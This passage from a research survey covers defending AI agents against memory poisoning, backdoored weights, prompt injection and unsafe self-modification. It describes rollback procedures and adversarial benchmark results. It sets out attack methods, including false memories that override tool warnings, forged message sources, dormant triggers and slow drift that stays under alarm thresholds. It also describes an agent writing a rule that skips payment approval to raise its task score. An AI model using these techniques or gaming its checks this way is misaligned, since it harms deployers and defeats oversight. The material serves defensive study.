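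The first signal could come from the manifest. If the model's hash changed without an approved update, the harness could refuse to start the agent, or start it with read-only tools. After an approved update, the harness could let the agent keep working but stop relying on the activation probe's old threshold until someone had retested it. Any review that used the same model would also need to move to a model with different weights, since a fault that caused a bad payment might also affect the review.

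A failed behaviour test could produce a more specific restriction. If the retrained office assistant skipped the approval step in a test, a person would have to confirm every payment above €5,000 until the company had repaired the model. This restriction should apply to all sessions. SafeHarness's restrictions expire after five safe actions, but this one should not, because a backdoor can stay inactive for far longer.

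An activation probe could add evidence about individual actions. The designer would have to measure how often the probe and the prompt filter both flag the same injection, to avoid counting it twice. A high probe score could trigger a separate review before the next tool call or prevent the agent from saving a new note. A low score should not cancel a warning about the weights, because a change to the weights may have made the probe unreliable.

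A warning about memory should also prompt checks on the weights. When someone finds the supplier's false note in June, the harness could use its provenance records to find the April payments that relied on it. The company could remove the records of those payments from future training data. It could also give an unapproved invoice to every model already trained on them, to see whether the model has learned to pay without approval.

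With a commercial model, the host would need to announce changes to the weights and share any probe scores. The deployer would need to report poisoned records that might have entered the host's training data.

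## Testing changes before they are kept and undoing them afterwards

Finding a manipulation does not undo what the agent has already done because of it. By the time someone found the supplier's false note in June, the office assistant had paid a €9,000 invoice and the company had trained the model on the record of that payment. An agent can also spread an attack through its own memory. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which an agent carries out a malicious action, receives no penalty and saves it as an example of success.

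Freezing the agent would prevent this but also stop the agent from learning. The alternative is to test each change before making it permanent, and to keep enough history to undo a bad change that passes the test.

### The Self-Healing Harness

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes new rules for itself but does not decide which ones to keep. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent has no access to the evaluator, the saved test cases or the record of decisions.

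1. An evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1 after each turn. The harness looks for a long stall at a low score, or a fall of more than 0.15 from the best score so far.
2. If the agent's latest tool call also scores badly, the harness saves the session as a test case and posts a notice.
3. The agent reads the notice and proposes a rule, such as checking the file path before any destructive action. The rule takes effect provisionally.
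4. The harness replays up to three failed sessions and two protected cases with the rule in force. A protected case is a saved session with at least one measure on which the agent did well.
5. The harness keeps or retires the rule according to the change in each score.

For session s and measure j, this change is

Δ_j(s) = new score − old score

The harness keeps the rule if the measure it was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

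When a session cannot be replayed, the harness monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least 5 percentage points less frequent. This forward trial includes no protected cases. If the harness has no earlier record of the failure, it uses 100% as the previous rate, so a rule can pass even if the failure recurs in two of the three sessions.

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on three benchmarks, with and without the harness, in 16 matched pairs. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the harness kept 1,244 and retired 1,062. It used replay to decide on 803 of the rules and rejected 383 of those. Of the rejected rules, 211 had helped with the failure they were written for but damaged a protected case. A test that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211, about a quarter of the rules decided by replay.

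The harness kept 1,244 rules, 420 of them after replay. The other 824, about two-thirds, passed the forward trial instead, so they were not tested against protected cases.

Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. In the largest comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The harness cost 1.72 times as much as the ordinary agent and took 1.7 to 7 times as long. The study did not include a version that accepted every rule without testing it, so the improvement may come from the rules themselves rather than the testing.

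Rules that pass separately can also do harm together. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna began 0.017 ahead of the ordinary agent and ended 0.016 behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The harness also replays all the saved cases under all the active rules, but this check missed the decline. It covers only sessions that once failed and flags only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, whereas this decline was small and spread over many tasks.

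### Changes that are harmful only under a trigger

A replay test can't reveal harm that none of the replayed sessions brings out. If one session in 100 contains the condition that makes a rule harmful, five randomly chosen sessions include it with probability

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

A trigger invented by an attacker may not occur in any ordinary session.

Scoring only task completion can favour an unsafe change. Suppose the office assistant stalls because an invoice has no second approval, and it proposes a rule to treat regular suppliers' invoices as approved. In the replay, the assistant pays the invoice and its task-completion score rises. The rule fails only if a protected case includes an unapproved invoice and the evaluator checks for approval. Tayebati and colleagues measured how reliably agents performed tasks, and they assume an agent isn't trying to defeat the test. A developer can add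 a separate check of the outcome.

A company can write its own protected cases, such as an unapproved invoice, and replay them to test every proposed rule. These cases cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. For other dangers, the source of a change may be more informative than its effects. If a rule rests on a claim in a supplier's email, the origin labels that Louck proposes could prevent the rule from authorising payments even though it passed every replay. Because a rule is already in force during its trial, the company should also simulate payments until the trial ends.

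### Measuring what survives a partial restoration

When a bad change does get through, restoring only the part that someone noticed may leave much of its effect in place. Tallam gives a way to express how much. Suppose an agent goes from state x to state x′. Total drift is

D(x, x′) = Σ α_i d_i(z_i, z_i′)

where z_i and z_i′ are the old and new states of part i, d_i is a distance suited to that part, and α_i is the part's importance for safety. Observable drift uses only what the people in charge can see:

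D_obs = d_O(O(x), O(x′))

Let R_k be a restoration that returns the parts down to depth k to their old state and leaves the deeper ones alone. In Tallam's ordering, the self-description is at depth 3, memory at 4 and weights changed in service at 5. The hysteresis ratio is the share of the drift that remains:

H_k = D(x, R_k(x′)) / (D(x, x′) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A ratio of 0 means that the restoration undid all the drift, and a ratio near 1 that it undid almost none. If the office assistant's memory contributed 2 units of drift and its weights 3, deleting the false note would leave 3 of the 5 units, a ratio of 0.6, but someone who could see only the memory store would observe no remaining drift.

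In practice, nobody has a common unit for changes to files, notes and weights, so Tallam estimated the ratio from behaviour.

### Restoring the self-description but keeping the memory

In Tallam's first experiment, GPT-4.1-mini began with a self-description that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. The edited version told it to be concise and decisive. During a memory phase, a user repeatedly asked for fast answers with few caveats, and the agent could save these exchanges. The agent then advised on five tasks: an emergency security patch, a suspicious payment, a possible data breach, a vendor contract and an untested software fix. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7.

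| Condition | Strength of the decisive trait | Match with the current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The hysteresis ratio is therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift (0.68) survived, even though a check of the file would have found the original text. But the saved messages were themselves requests for speed, and one asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent that never had the edited description might have answered the same way after reading them. Tallam did not test that case, so the figure may measure obedience to the user rather than after-effects of the edit. The experiment was also small, with one family of models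 and five tasks.

A second experiment tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, each with three random seeds. The memory this time was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Tallam replaced the judge with embedding drift, a measure that converts two answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and calculates how far apart they are. The table gives the average distance from the answers produced with the original description and no memory.

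| Model | Edited, no memory | Edited, with memory | Restored, memory kept | Hysteresis ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 | 0.80 |

Tallam calculated a ratio for each pair of answers and averaged those ratios, so the last column differs slightly from a ratio of the column averages. Counting changed characters gave even higher ratios, 0.92 and 0.95, but that measure is sensitive to answer length, which varied widely.

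Tallam warns that no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory, so the results can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from the general effect of adding text to the prompt. The design makes the general effect the more likely explanation, because the 50 items were written in advance and the prompt after the restoration apparently contained nothing that the edit had produced. A model that had never received the edited description would have been given the same text.

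Tallam planned a study of 2,700 responses to settle the matter, with one condition that clears the memory and another that replaces it with neutral text of the same length. No results seem to have appeared by October 2026. The neutral-text condition should be more informative because, as Tallam notes, clearing the memory as well as restoring the description gives a model behind an API exactly its original input, so the drift has to disappear apart from random variation. Likewise, if an attacked agent's weights and tools are unchanged, restoring all the text it reads restores its behaviour, but the company has to find all that text and decide how much of it to give up.

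### Restoring each layer

Rollback is rare in published systems. Ding and colleagues found some form of it in 27 of the 435 works they surveyed. SafeHarness, for instance, restores checkpoints but not weights.

**Weights.** If the company kept its May fine-tuning in a separate adapter, it can undo the training by removing the adapter. If it merged the changes into the model, it needs a checkpoint from before the training. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that the company must also check adapters and other agents that inherited the changes. Removing the influence of a few records from trained weights is harder than restoring a checkpoint because, as Ding and colleagues report, the result depends on the order of the training stages. With a commercial model, only the host can restore an earlier version.

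If the agent's standing instructions are altered, the company can reinstall the last approved version and compare its hash with the one in the manifest. It also needs to check separately any notes the agent saved while the altered file was in use.

Deleting the false note from memory is not enough if the agent has used it to write other notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how contamination can return through summaries, search indexes and copies. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes a signed record for each entry and a graph showing which entries the model derived from which. An operator can follow the graph from the supplier's email to the assistant's note, and from there to a monthly summary that repeats it.

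A simpler record of each memory entry's source also helps with recovery. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that the source field was the most useful one for recovering a poisoned store, though this result comes from the paper's own benchmark. The format hides deleted entries by default instead of erasing them, which preserves evidence and lets an operator undo a mistaken deletion.

Without such records, a company could try to weaken suspicious entries gradually. DREAM, the system in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent each entry and looks for entries that react unusually. It then multiplies the retrieval weight of a suspicious entry by e^(−λ) in each cycle, where

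λ = λ₀(1 + ks)(1 − c)

Here, λ₀ and k are constants, s is the level of suspicion and c reflects how useful and reliable the entry has been. Liu, Liang and colleagues report that DREAM cut the success of backdoor attacks on memory by more than 95%. The supplier's note might withstand DREAM better than those attacks did, because it is an ordinary sentence and had helped the assistant finish its work. As c approaches 1, λ approaches zero and the entry hardly fades. An entry with a low weight also remains in the store.

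### The order of the steps

A contaminated layer can recontaminate a restored one. The following restoration order is an inference from the results above, and nobody appears to have tested it on an agent with all three layers compromised.

1. Pause payments, memory writes and training, and copy the agent's current state and logs. Ask the bank to recall the payment at once.
2. Use the provenance records to find the earliest bad entry, everything derived from it and every training run that used it.
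3. Restore the weights. A model that has learned to skip approvals could misread the restored instructions, and it can't be trusted to sort its own notes.
4. Restore the standing instructions, tool definitions and permissions.
5. Withdraw the suspect memories, then rebuild summaries and search indexes from the remaining entries.
6. Test the complete agent and restart it with limited tools.
7. Retrain on the cleaned records if the lost learning is worth recovering.

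The agent should not resume before step 5 is complete. In one case from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the system returned a simulated household to the moment before the agent picked up a hand towel, which had blocked its progress. The agent still had its notes, which led it away from the cloth it needed, and it made the same mistake again.

Erasing everything the agent knows about the incident can also cause harm. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that restoring an agent does not generally restore outside systems such as mailboxes and payment services. If the office assistant returned to its state of 9 April, its notes would list the €9,000 invoice as unpaid, and it might pay it again. Ding and colleagues also describe how a restored agent can word a request slightly differently, so that the outside service treats it as new. Restoring the agent can likewise make a used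 approval valid again. The list of completed payments and used approvals therefore has to stay outside the restored state. *Planarian* (2026) restores files and remote databases together where it can, but deliberately keeps the agent's knowledge of failed attempts. After an attack, the operator would have to check that knowledge before letting the agent keep it.

### What the agent loses, and how to check the result

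The safest way to restore an assistant's memory usually discards the largest amount of legitimate learning. Suppose the assistant has saved 1,500 notes since 2 March, of which 12 derive from the supplier's email. Restoring the store as it was on 2 March removes all 12, along with 1,488 harmless notes. Using the lineage graph to remove only the notes derived from the email could save nearly all the harmless ones, but it would miss any poisoned note whose origin the harness failed to record. A company could also restore the old store and readmit later notes in stages, beginning with those from trusted sources.

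Removing the May adapter also discards everything the model learned in May, such as a new format for letters. Another training run on the cleaned records should recover most of this. If the agent writes its own rules, the company should retest any adopted between March and June, because they passed their tests on a contaminated agent.

The final tests should examine what the agent does as well as what it remembers. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) includes test questions for use after a rollback. In one, the agent has to state its mission, and in another it has to choose between four plans according to its priorities. Testers could similarly ask the office assistant to state the approval rule, then give it an unapproved invoice for €7,000. Comparing it with an agent that never had the false note would be an even better test. The memory-security survey describes a benchmark, After-DeleteBench,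 that makes this kind of comparison.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends a written record of each deletion, listing the places and derived entries that someone checked, the tests they ran and anything they could not reach. If the company used a commercial model, what they could not reach might include the host's training data.

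## What adversarial tests show about combined defences

Adversarial tests can show whether combined defences stop more attacks than the best of them would alone. The result depends on which layers the attacker could change and whether the attacker knew about the defences. Most published tests use fixed attacks on one or two layers and do not alter the model's weights.

### Attacks on two layers at once

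Agent Security Bench, a benchmark from 2024, included mixed attacks, which combine prompt injections with each other or with a poisoned memory. It covered ten injection attacks, one memory-poisoning attack and 11 defences, on 13 models with more than 420 tools, according to *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026). *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) reports that the defences reduced attack success inconsistently, and in some settings did no better than having no defence. According to *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), the benchmark does not separately score whether the agent saved a malicious memory, what the memory contained and whether the agent later acted on it. A failed attack therefore doesn't show which step a defence interrupted.

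In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) tested a newer attack on two layers. The attacker installs a malicious tool and plants a false memory that the user has approved the tool and that nobody needs to review it again. The tool is described as summarising the computer's status, but it runs the attacker's commands and sends back the output. The attacker then waits for a user to ask for a routine inspection.

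The defender could only add warnings to the prompt, not remove the tool or the memory. It labelled the tool with an instruction to inspect the tool's code before using it, and to refuse if the model couldn't read the code. Before the memory, it added a statement that past records were unverified and could not authorise a tool call. Han ran three agent programs with three models each, for 180 cases per condition. The table gives the share of cases in which the model carried out at least part of the malicious behaviour.

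| Attack | Warnings | Model complied at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool | None | 90.6% |
| Malicious tool | Tool label | 9.4% |
| Malicious tool and false memory | Tool label | 61.7% |
| Malicious tool and false memory | Tool label and memory statement | 4.4% |

The tool label alone seemed nearly sufficient when the attacker didn't use memory, but it lost about two-thirds of its benefit when the attacker did. Adding the memory statement restored the protection. These figures don't show how well the memory statement would work without the tool label.

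On GLM, the label could outweigh the false memory, but on DeepSeek and MiniMax the false memory usually outweighed the label. A placeholder of the same length had almost no effect, so the label's wording mattered. In tests with a second malicious tool, the attacker obtained data in every case without a label and in none with one. With the label in place, adding the false memory raised the attacker's success rate to 60.0%, and then adding the memory statement lowered it to 1.7%.

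Both warnings depend on the model obeying them. An attacker who knew about the memory statement could plant a memory claiming that someone had since verified the records. The label was less effective when the malicious tool was the only one that could do the task. Far less data reached the attacker, but information still leaked locally in 76.1% of cases. Han treats such labels as a supplement to permissions, sandboxing and human review.

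### Finding out which layer stopped an attack

An attack success rate doesn't show which layer stopped the failed attacks. Suppose two agents each let 20 of 100 attacks through. In the first, the model refuses the other 80. In the second, the model tries to carry out all 100 and the harness blocks 80. The first agent could lose its protection when its model is replaced, and the second could lose it through a careless change to the harness.

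In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han therefore divides outcomes into four classes.

| Class | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task |
| B | The model began the malicious behaviour and then stopped by itself |
| C | The model carried out the behaviour, but the agent's software blocked it |
| D | The attacker achieved the goal |

To tell the classes apart, Han recorded all traffic between the agent and the model at a gateway that neither the agent nor the attacker could alter. The 1,000 test cases covered three agent programs and five models. In each case, another agent sent the target a request designed to make it install a program that the attacker could later use to extract data. Han tuned the attack to produce a range of outcomes, so the rates do not estimate how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

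Labelling content from other agents, tools and memory as untrusted helped the models recognise the attack. Han tested these labels mainly on one agent program, Hermes, and followed up with a larger experiment in *The Envelope Layer*. Strong labels reduced the model's compliance rate by 56 to 61 percentage points, and weaker labels reduced it by a quarter to half as much.

Han then let the attacker add a line that made the message appear to come from the local user. The added line weakened the strong labels but did not cancel their overall benefit, and its effect differed between agent programs. The agent's existing memory had a larger effect than any change to the labels. Records of past successes made the model more likely to comply, while records of failures made it less likely. A label tested with an empty memory may therefore perform quite differently on an agent that has been working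 for months.

### Six defences against one delayed attack

Leong compared defences placed at different points along the path of a single attack. In the first session, the agent searches a document library for compliance rules and saves what it finds. The attacker has planted a document in the library that tells staff to copy outgoing email to a supposed audit address. After two harmless sessions, a user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. The attack succeeds if the agent emails the attacker.

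Leong tested each defence separately on nine open-weight models, with 40 attacks per model.

| Defence | Where it acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that keeps only relevant text | User's request | The filter never received the malicious document |
| Filter for injected instructions | User's request | The filter never received the malicious document |
| Small classifier | Retrieved documents | The classifier did not flag the document |
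| Small language model as judge | Retrieved documents | The judge did not flag the document |
| Four security rules | System prompt | Attacks succeeded 77.8% of the time |
| Removal of the memory recall tool | Agent's tools | Attacks never succeeded on eight of the nine models |

No improvement to the filters on the user's request would have helped, because they were in the wrong place. The checks on retrieved documents were in a useful place but too weak. Leong had built the classifier from only 60 examples, and the judge had 1.5 billion parameters. When Leong showed the same document to three leading commercial models, they flagged it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against screening retrieved documents with a strong model.

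Removing the recall tool worked because the agent could no longer read its stored notes. It could still list their names, but being unable to read them is a severe loss of function that leaves little reason to keep notes. The attack success rate on the ninth model rose from 0% to 100%, but the rise did not recur after a restart, so Leong does not count it as an effect of the defence.

The defence also left another path open. In further tests, three models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI found the malicious document in the library again and followed its instructions without using memory. Attacks on these models succeeded between 32.5% and 97.5% of the time. Removing recall and screening the library with a strong model might close both paths, but Leong did not combine the defences.

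The set-up favoured the attacker. The library held only three documents, two of them malicious, and nearly every search returned all three. Leong had also chosen models that always saved the instruction, so the comparison covers only what happened after it was saved. The results are useful for comparing defences but not for estimating a realistic success rate.

A separate test of 29 versions of commercial models shows how a test can make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never emailed the attacker in 40 runs each, but the user had asked only for a draft, and these models sent almost no email. When Leong supplied the text and asked them to send it, they leaked it in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively. An even earlier test had missed the problem because the malicious document was not in the library. A result of zero leaks is evidence of safety only if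 the attack reached the agent and the task gave it a chance to cause the harm.

### Comparing a combination with its parts

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the clearest comparisons between a combined defence and its components. Its benchmark has 1,227 cases in which malicious content reaches memory through a user's message, a tool's output or another agent. Some attacks use a single harmful entry. Others spread the harm over several entries that each look harmless, or plant a dormant entry that takes effect only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report.

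The combined defence ranks memories by the reliability of their source, checks whether new entries are consistent with old ones, and filters out unusual entries. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent behaved as the attacker wanted, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | All attacks | Single entry | Several entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
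| Source ranking | 52.4 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Consistency check | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Filter for unusual entries | 43.4 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 |
| All three | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| All three, if independent | 11.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 18.3 |

Attacks succeeded roughly half as often against the combination as against its best part alone. The combination also beat the best separate defence, a language model that judged entries before the agent stored them, which let through 17.8% of attacks. The agents' accuracy without an attack fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%.

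The last row is a calculation from the rows above it. If b₀ is the rate without a defence and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the rates with each part alone, independent parts would give

b = b₀ × (b₁/b₀) × (b₂/b₀) × (b₃/b₀)

The overall result is close to what independence predicts, but it averages two opposite patterns. The combination let through four times as many attacks that use several entries as independent parts would have. Such an attack needs all its pieces, so removing any one of them stops it, and the three methods may well have stopped the same easily broken attacks. Against dormant entries, the combination did better than predicted, which suggests that each part caught attacks the others missed.

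All three parts protect memory, so the experiment tests several checks on one layer but no links between layers. Gao and colleagues also fixed the attacks in advance and did not rewrite them to defeat this combination, although some were of a kind that could pass checks on individual entries.

### Two ablations with different answers

An ablation can measure a part's contribution by adding parts one after another or by removing one part from the complete system. Let v(S) be the share of attacks that a set of parts S stops, and let N be the complete set. Adding parts in order credits part i with

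v({1, …, i}) − v({1, …, i − 1})

while removing it from the complete system credits it with

v(N) − v(N without i)

Adding defences one at a time and removing them one at a time can give very different measures of what each contributes. Suppose two filters each stop the same 80 of 100 attacks. When they are added in order, the first appears to stop 80 attacks and the second none. When either is removed from the pair, the other still stops all 80, so both look useless. Testing every combination avoids this problem, and with three defences there are only eight.

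Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spider-Sense*, removed parts from a complete system. They instruct an agent to look for signs of danger in the user's request, its own plan, each action and each result. If the agent finds any, it sends the item to a checker, which compares it with stored attack patterns and has a language model analyse anything it can't match confidently. On the researchers' own benchmark, this defence reduced attack success on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 35.2% to 9.5%, and the false positive rate from 51.4% to 19.1%.

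When Yu and colleagues switched off the agent's attention to its actions, attack success rose by 29.9 percentage points. Switching it off at any other stage also caused a clear rise, so the remaining stages evidently could not make up for a missing one. But the researchers had written attacks for each of the four stages, so attacks aimed at a disabled stage met much less opposition. It is uncertain whether real attackers would spread their efforts the same way.

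A second ablation tested the checker without each of its two steps. Protection fell sharply without the language model's analysis. Removing the comparison with stored patterns left protection about the same but made the checker much slower. A component can therefore be worth keeping because it saves time, even if it stops no additional attacks.

All four stages also depend on the same model to detect danger, so altered weights could disable them together. The benchmark does not test this because it changes what the agent receives from users, tools and memory, but not the model.

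*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a memory store, also called MutMem, that keeps suspicious entries but gives them signed labels, which it uses when selecting entries for the agent. The test used 100 questions, each with five passages written to produce a wrong answer, and added three defences one at a time. The first applies the stored labels, the second looks for suspicious passages during a search, and the third withholds suspect passages from the prompt.

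| Parts in use | Questions where poison was among the top five results | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| First | 0% | 68% | 65% |
| First and second | 0% | 68% | 71% |
| All three | 0% | 69% | 69% |

The first part removed all the poison and raised accuracy from 40% to 65%, a statistically significant improvement. The second part changed no selections, so the model received the same prompts with and without it, and the further six-point gain is random variation in the model's answers. The third part never had anything to withhold.

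The second and third parts may still be useful despite this result. MutMem gives a lasting label when several passages saved in one session begin with the same unusual, question-like wording. A lone passage of this kind gets no lasting label and is only treated with caution during a particular search. Since every attack planted five passages together, the first part caught them all. A test with one planted passage per question could leave attacks for the second part to catch.

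Saidi had also adjusted the labelling method on the same 100 questions, so it may work less well against new attacks. An attacker who knew the method could vary the opening words or spread the passages over several sessions.

Spider-Sense and MutMem don't contradict each other, because Yu and colleagues used a variety of attacks, some aimed at each stage, while Saidi used one kind that the first part of the defence could recognise.

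### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail once attackers can study it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. An attacker facing several defences can look for weaknesses they share, so a combination may help less than tests with fixed attacks suggest.

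*Hidden in Memory* reports a similar problem with persistent memory. Its automated search revised the attack after each failure, without access to the weights, system prompt or memory store. On GPT-5.5, up to 99.8% of attempts to plant a false memory succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, saving only 15 of 200 false memories intended to influence its actions. Some defences reduced the number of false memories saved, but the paper describes them as brittle across models and against adaptive attacks.

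The chance that a false memory does harm is the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(saved) × P(retrieved if saved) × P(used if retrieved)

If an attack succeeds 60% of the time, three separate defences that each halve the success rate would reduce it to 7.5%. If the attacker then bypasses the first defence, the rate rises to 15%, still a quarter of the original. This is a good reason to place defences at different stages, provided that one change to the attack cannot defeat them all.

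An attacker may also try to make the defence itself disrupt legitimate work. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that writes new rules after observing successful attacks. The attacker doesn't need access to those rules, because a genuine attack can lead the defence to write a rule that also causes lasting interference with legitimate work. The rule may still block the original attack, so measuring only the attack success rate would show an improvement.

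### Attacks that develop slowly

University of Calgary researchers examined 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, one of the researchers describes four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow drift and backdoor triggers could escape checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions, which supports testing over longer periods. However, the article gives no detection rates, and simulations can't show how common the problem is in deployed agents.

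Comparing an agent only with its previous session can miss gradual changes. Suppose a company scores an agent's willingness to skip approvals from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm if the score changes by more than 0.10 between sessions. An attacker who raises the score by 0.02 each session could take it from 0 to 1 in 50 sessions without an alarm. If the company also compared each session with the original agent, the change would reach 0.12 after six sessions and trigger the alarm, though legitimate learning could trigger it too.

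Waiting for a suspicious memory to expire may not stop an attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes attacks that later memory updates can renew, so the malicious content keeps affecting new sessions. A test that stops after the first harmful action would miss these later effects.

One way to investigate a slow attack is to rerun a task without a particular memory. *DriftGuard* uses this kind of causal analysis to estimate how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour. Gao and colleagues measure the effect of entry i as

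Δ_i = d(r, r_−i)

where r is the original response, r_−i is the response without the entry, and d measures the difference between them. Removing the planted entry changed 95.7% of bad responses to clean ones in attacks with a single entry, and 92.2% in attacks with a dormant one.

A test of a dormant memory entry has to include the situation that activates it. Gao and colleagues found that such an entry had much more influence when its trigger was present than in ordinary use, so an operator who reran only ordinary tasks could wrongly conclude that the entry was harmless.

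If an attack needs several entries, examining their effects separately can also mislead. Gao and colleagues therefore compare the separate effects of two entries with the effect of removing both:

Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − d(r, r_−ij)

Suppose removing either or both of two memory entries stops a harmful payment. If stopping the payment counts as a difference of 1, then Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The positive value shows that the two entries worked together. Checking every pair in a large memory store would take a lot of computation, but an operator could check only pairs of entries the agent had retrieved for the payment.

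### What the benchmarks now cover

Benchmarks newer than Chu's survey cover attacks that span multiple sessions. *MemoryDojo* has 93 task sequences that each stay within one subject area and last 3 to 35 sessions, and 31 that mix tasks from four areas and last 5 to 60 sessions. The benchmark can also add long harmless conversations before the attack to test whether the planted content still has an effect when the memory is crowded.

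Other benchmarks test particular ways memory can fail. *MemPoison* covers entries that are harmful only in combination or under a trigger, and the benchmark in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* covers four routes into the memory store. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's notes preserve the difference between a user's decision and an outsider's claim. The notes failed to preserve it in 48 of 49 configurations.

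The table compares what the attacker could do in the main tests.

| Test | What the attacker could influence | How far the attack responded to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Han's malicious tool | A tool and memory | The false memory contradicted the tool label |
| Han's messages between agents | Incoming messages | The attacker forged the message's source |
| Leong | Documents, and memory through them | The attack stayed fixed |
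| Gao and colleagues | Memory, through messages and tools | The cases stayed fixed |
| Yu and colleagues | Requests, retrieved memory and tool outputs | The attacks targeted particular stages |
| Saidi | Stored passages | The passages stayed fixed |
| *Hidden in Memory* | Outside documents, and memory through them | The attacker also tried adaptive attacks |

None of these tests lets one attacker alter weights, memory and prompts together. Gao and colleagues exclude tampering with weights, and the attacker in *Hidden in Memory* has no access to them. BackdoorAgent, from Feng and colleagues, attacks only one component at a time. These benchmarks therefore cannot show how a cross-layer defence would perform against an attacker who alters all three, though a test of that may exist elsewhere.

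A thorough test would be large. If each layer is either clean or attacked, there are eight possible attack conditions, including one with no attack. Three defences that can each be on or off give another eight, for 64 combinations. A standard formula estimates the number of runs needed in each to distinguish attack success rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one:

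n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing 10% from 5% takes about 430 runs per combination, or about 27,500 in total. To learn whether sharing warnings between defences helps, the testers would also have to run every combination of two or more defences with and without sharing. This adds 32 combinations and brings the total to about 41,000 runs for a single model. Testers could start with about 1,300 runs by comparing the complete system with shared warnings, the same defences without sharing, and the best single defence against an attack on all three layers.
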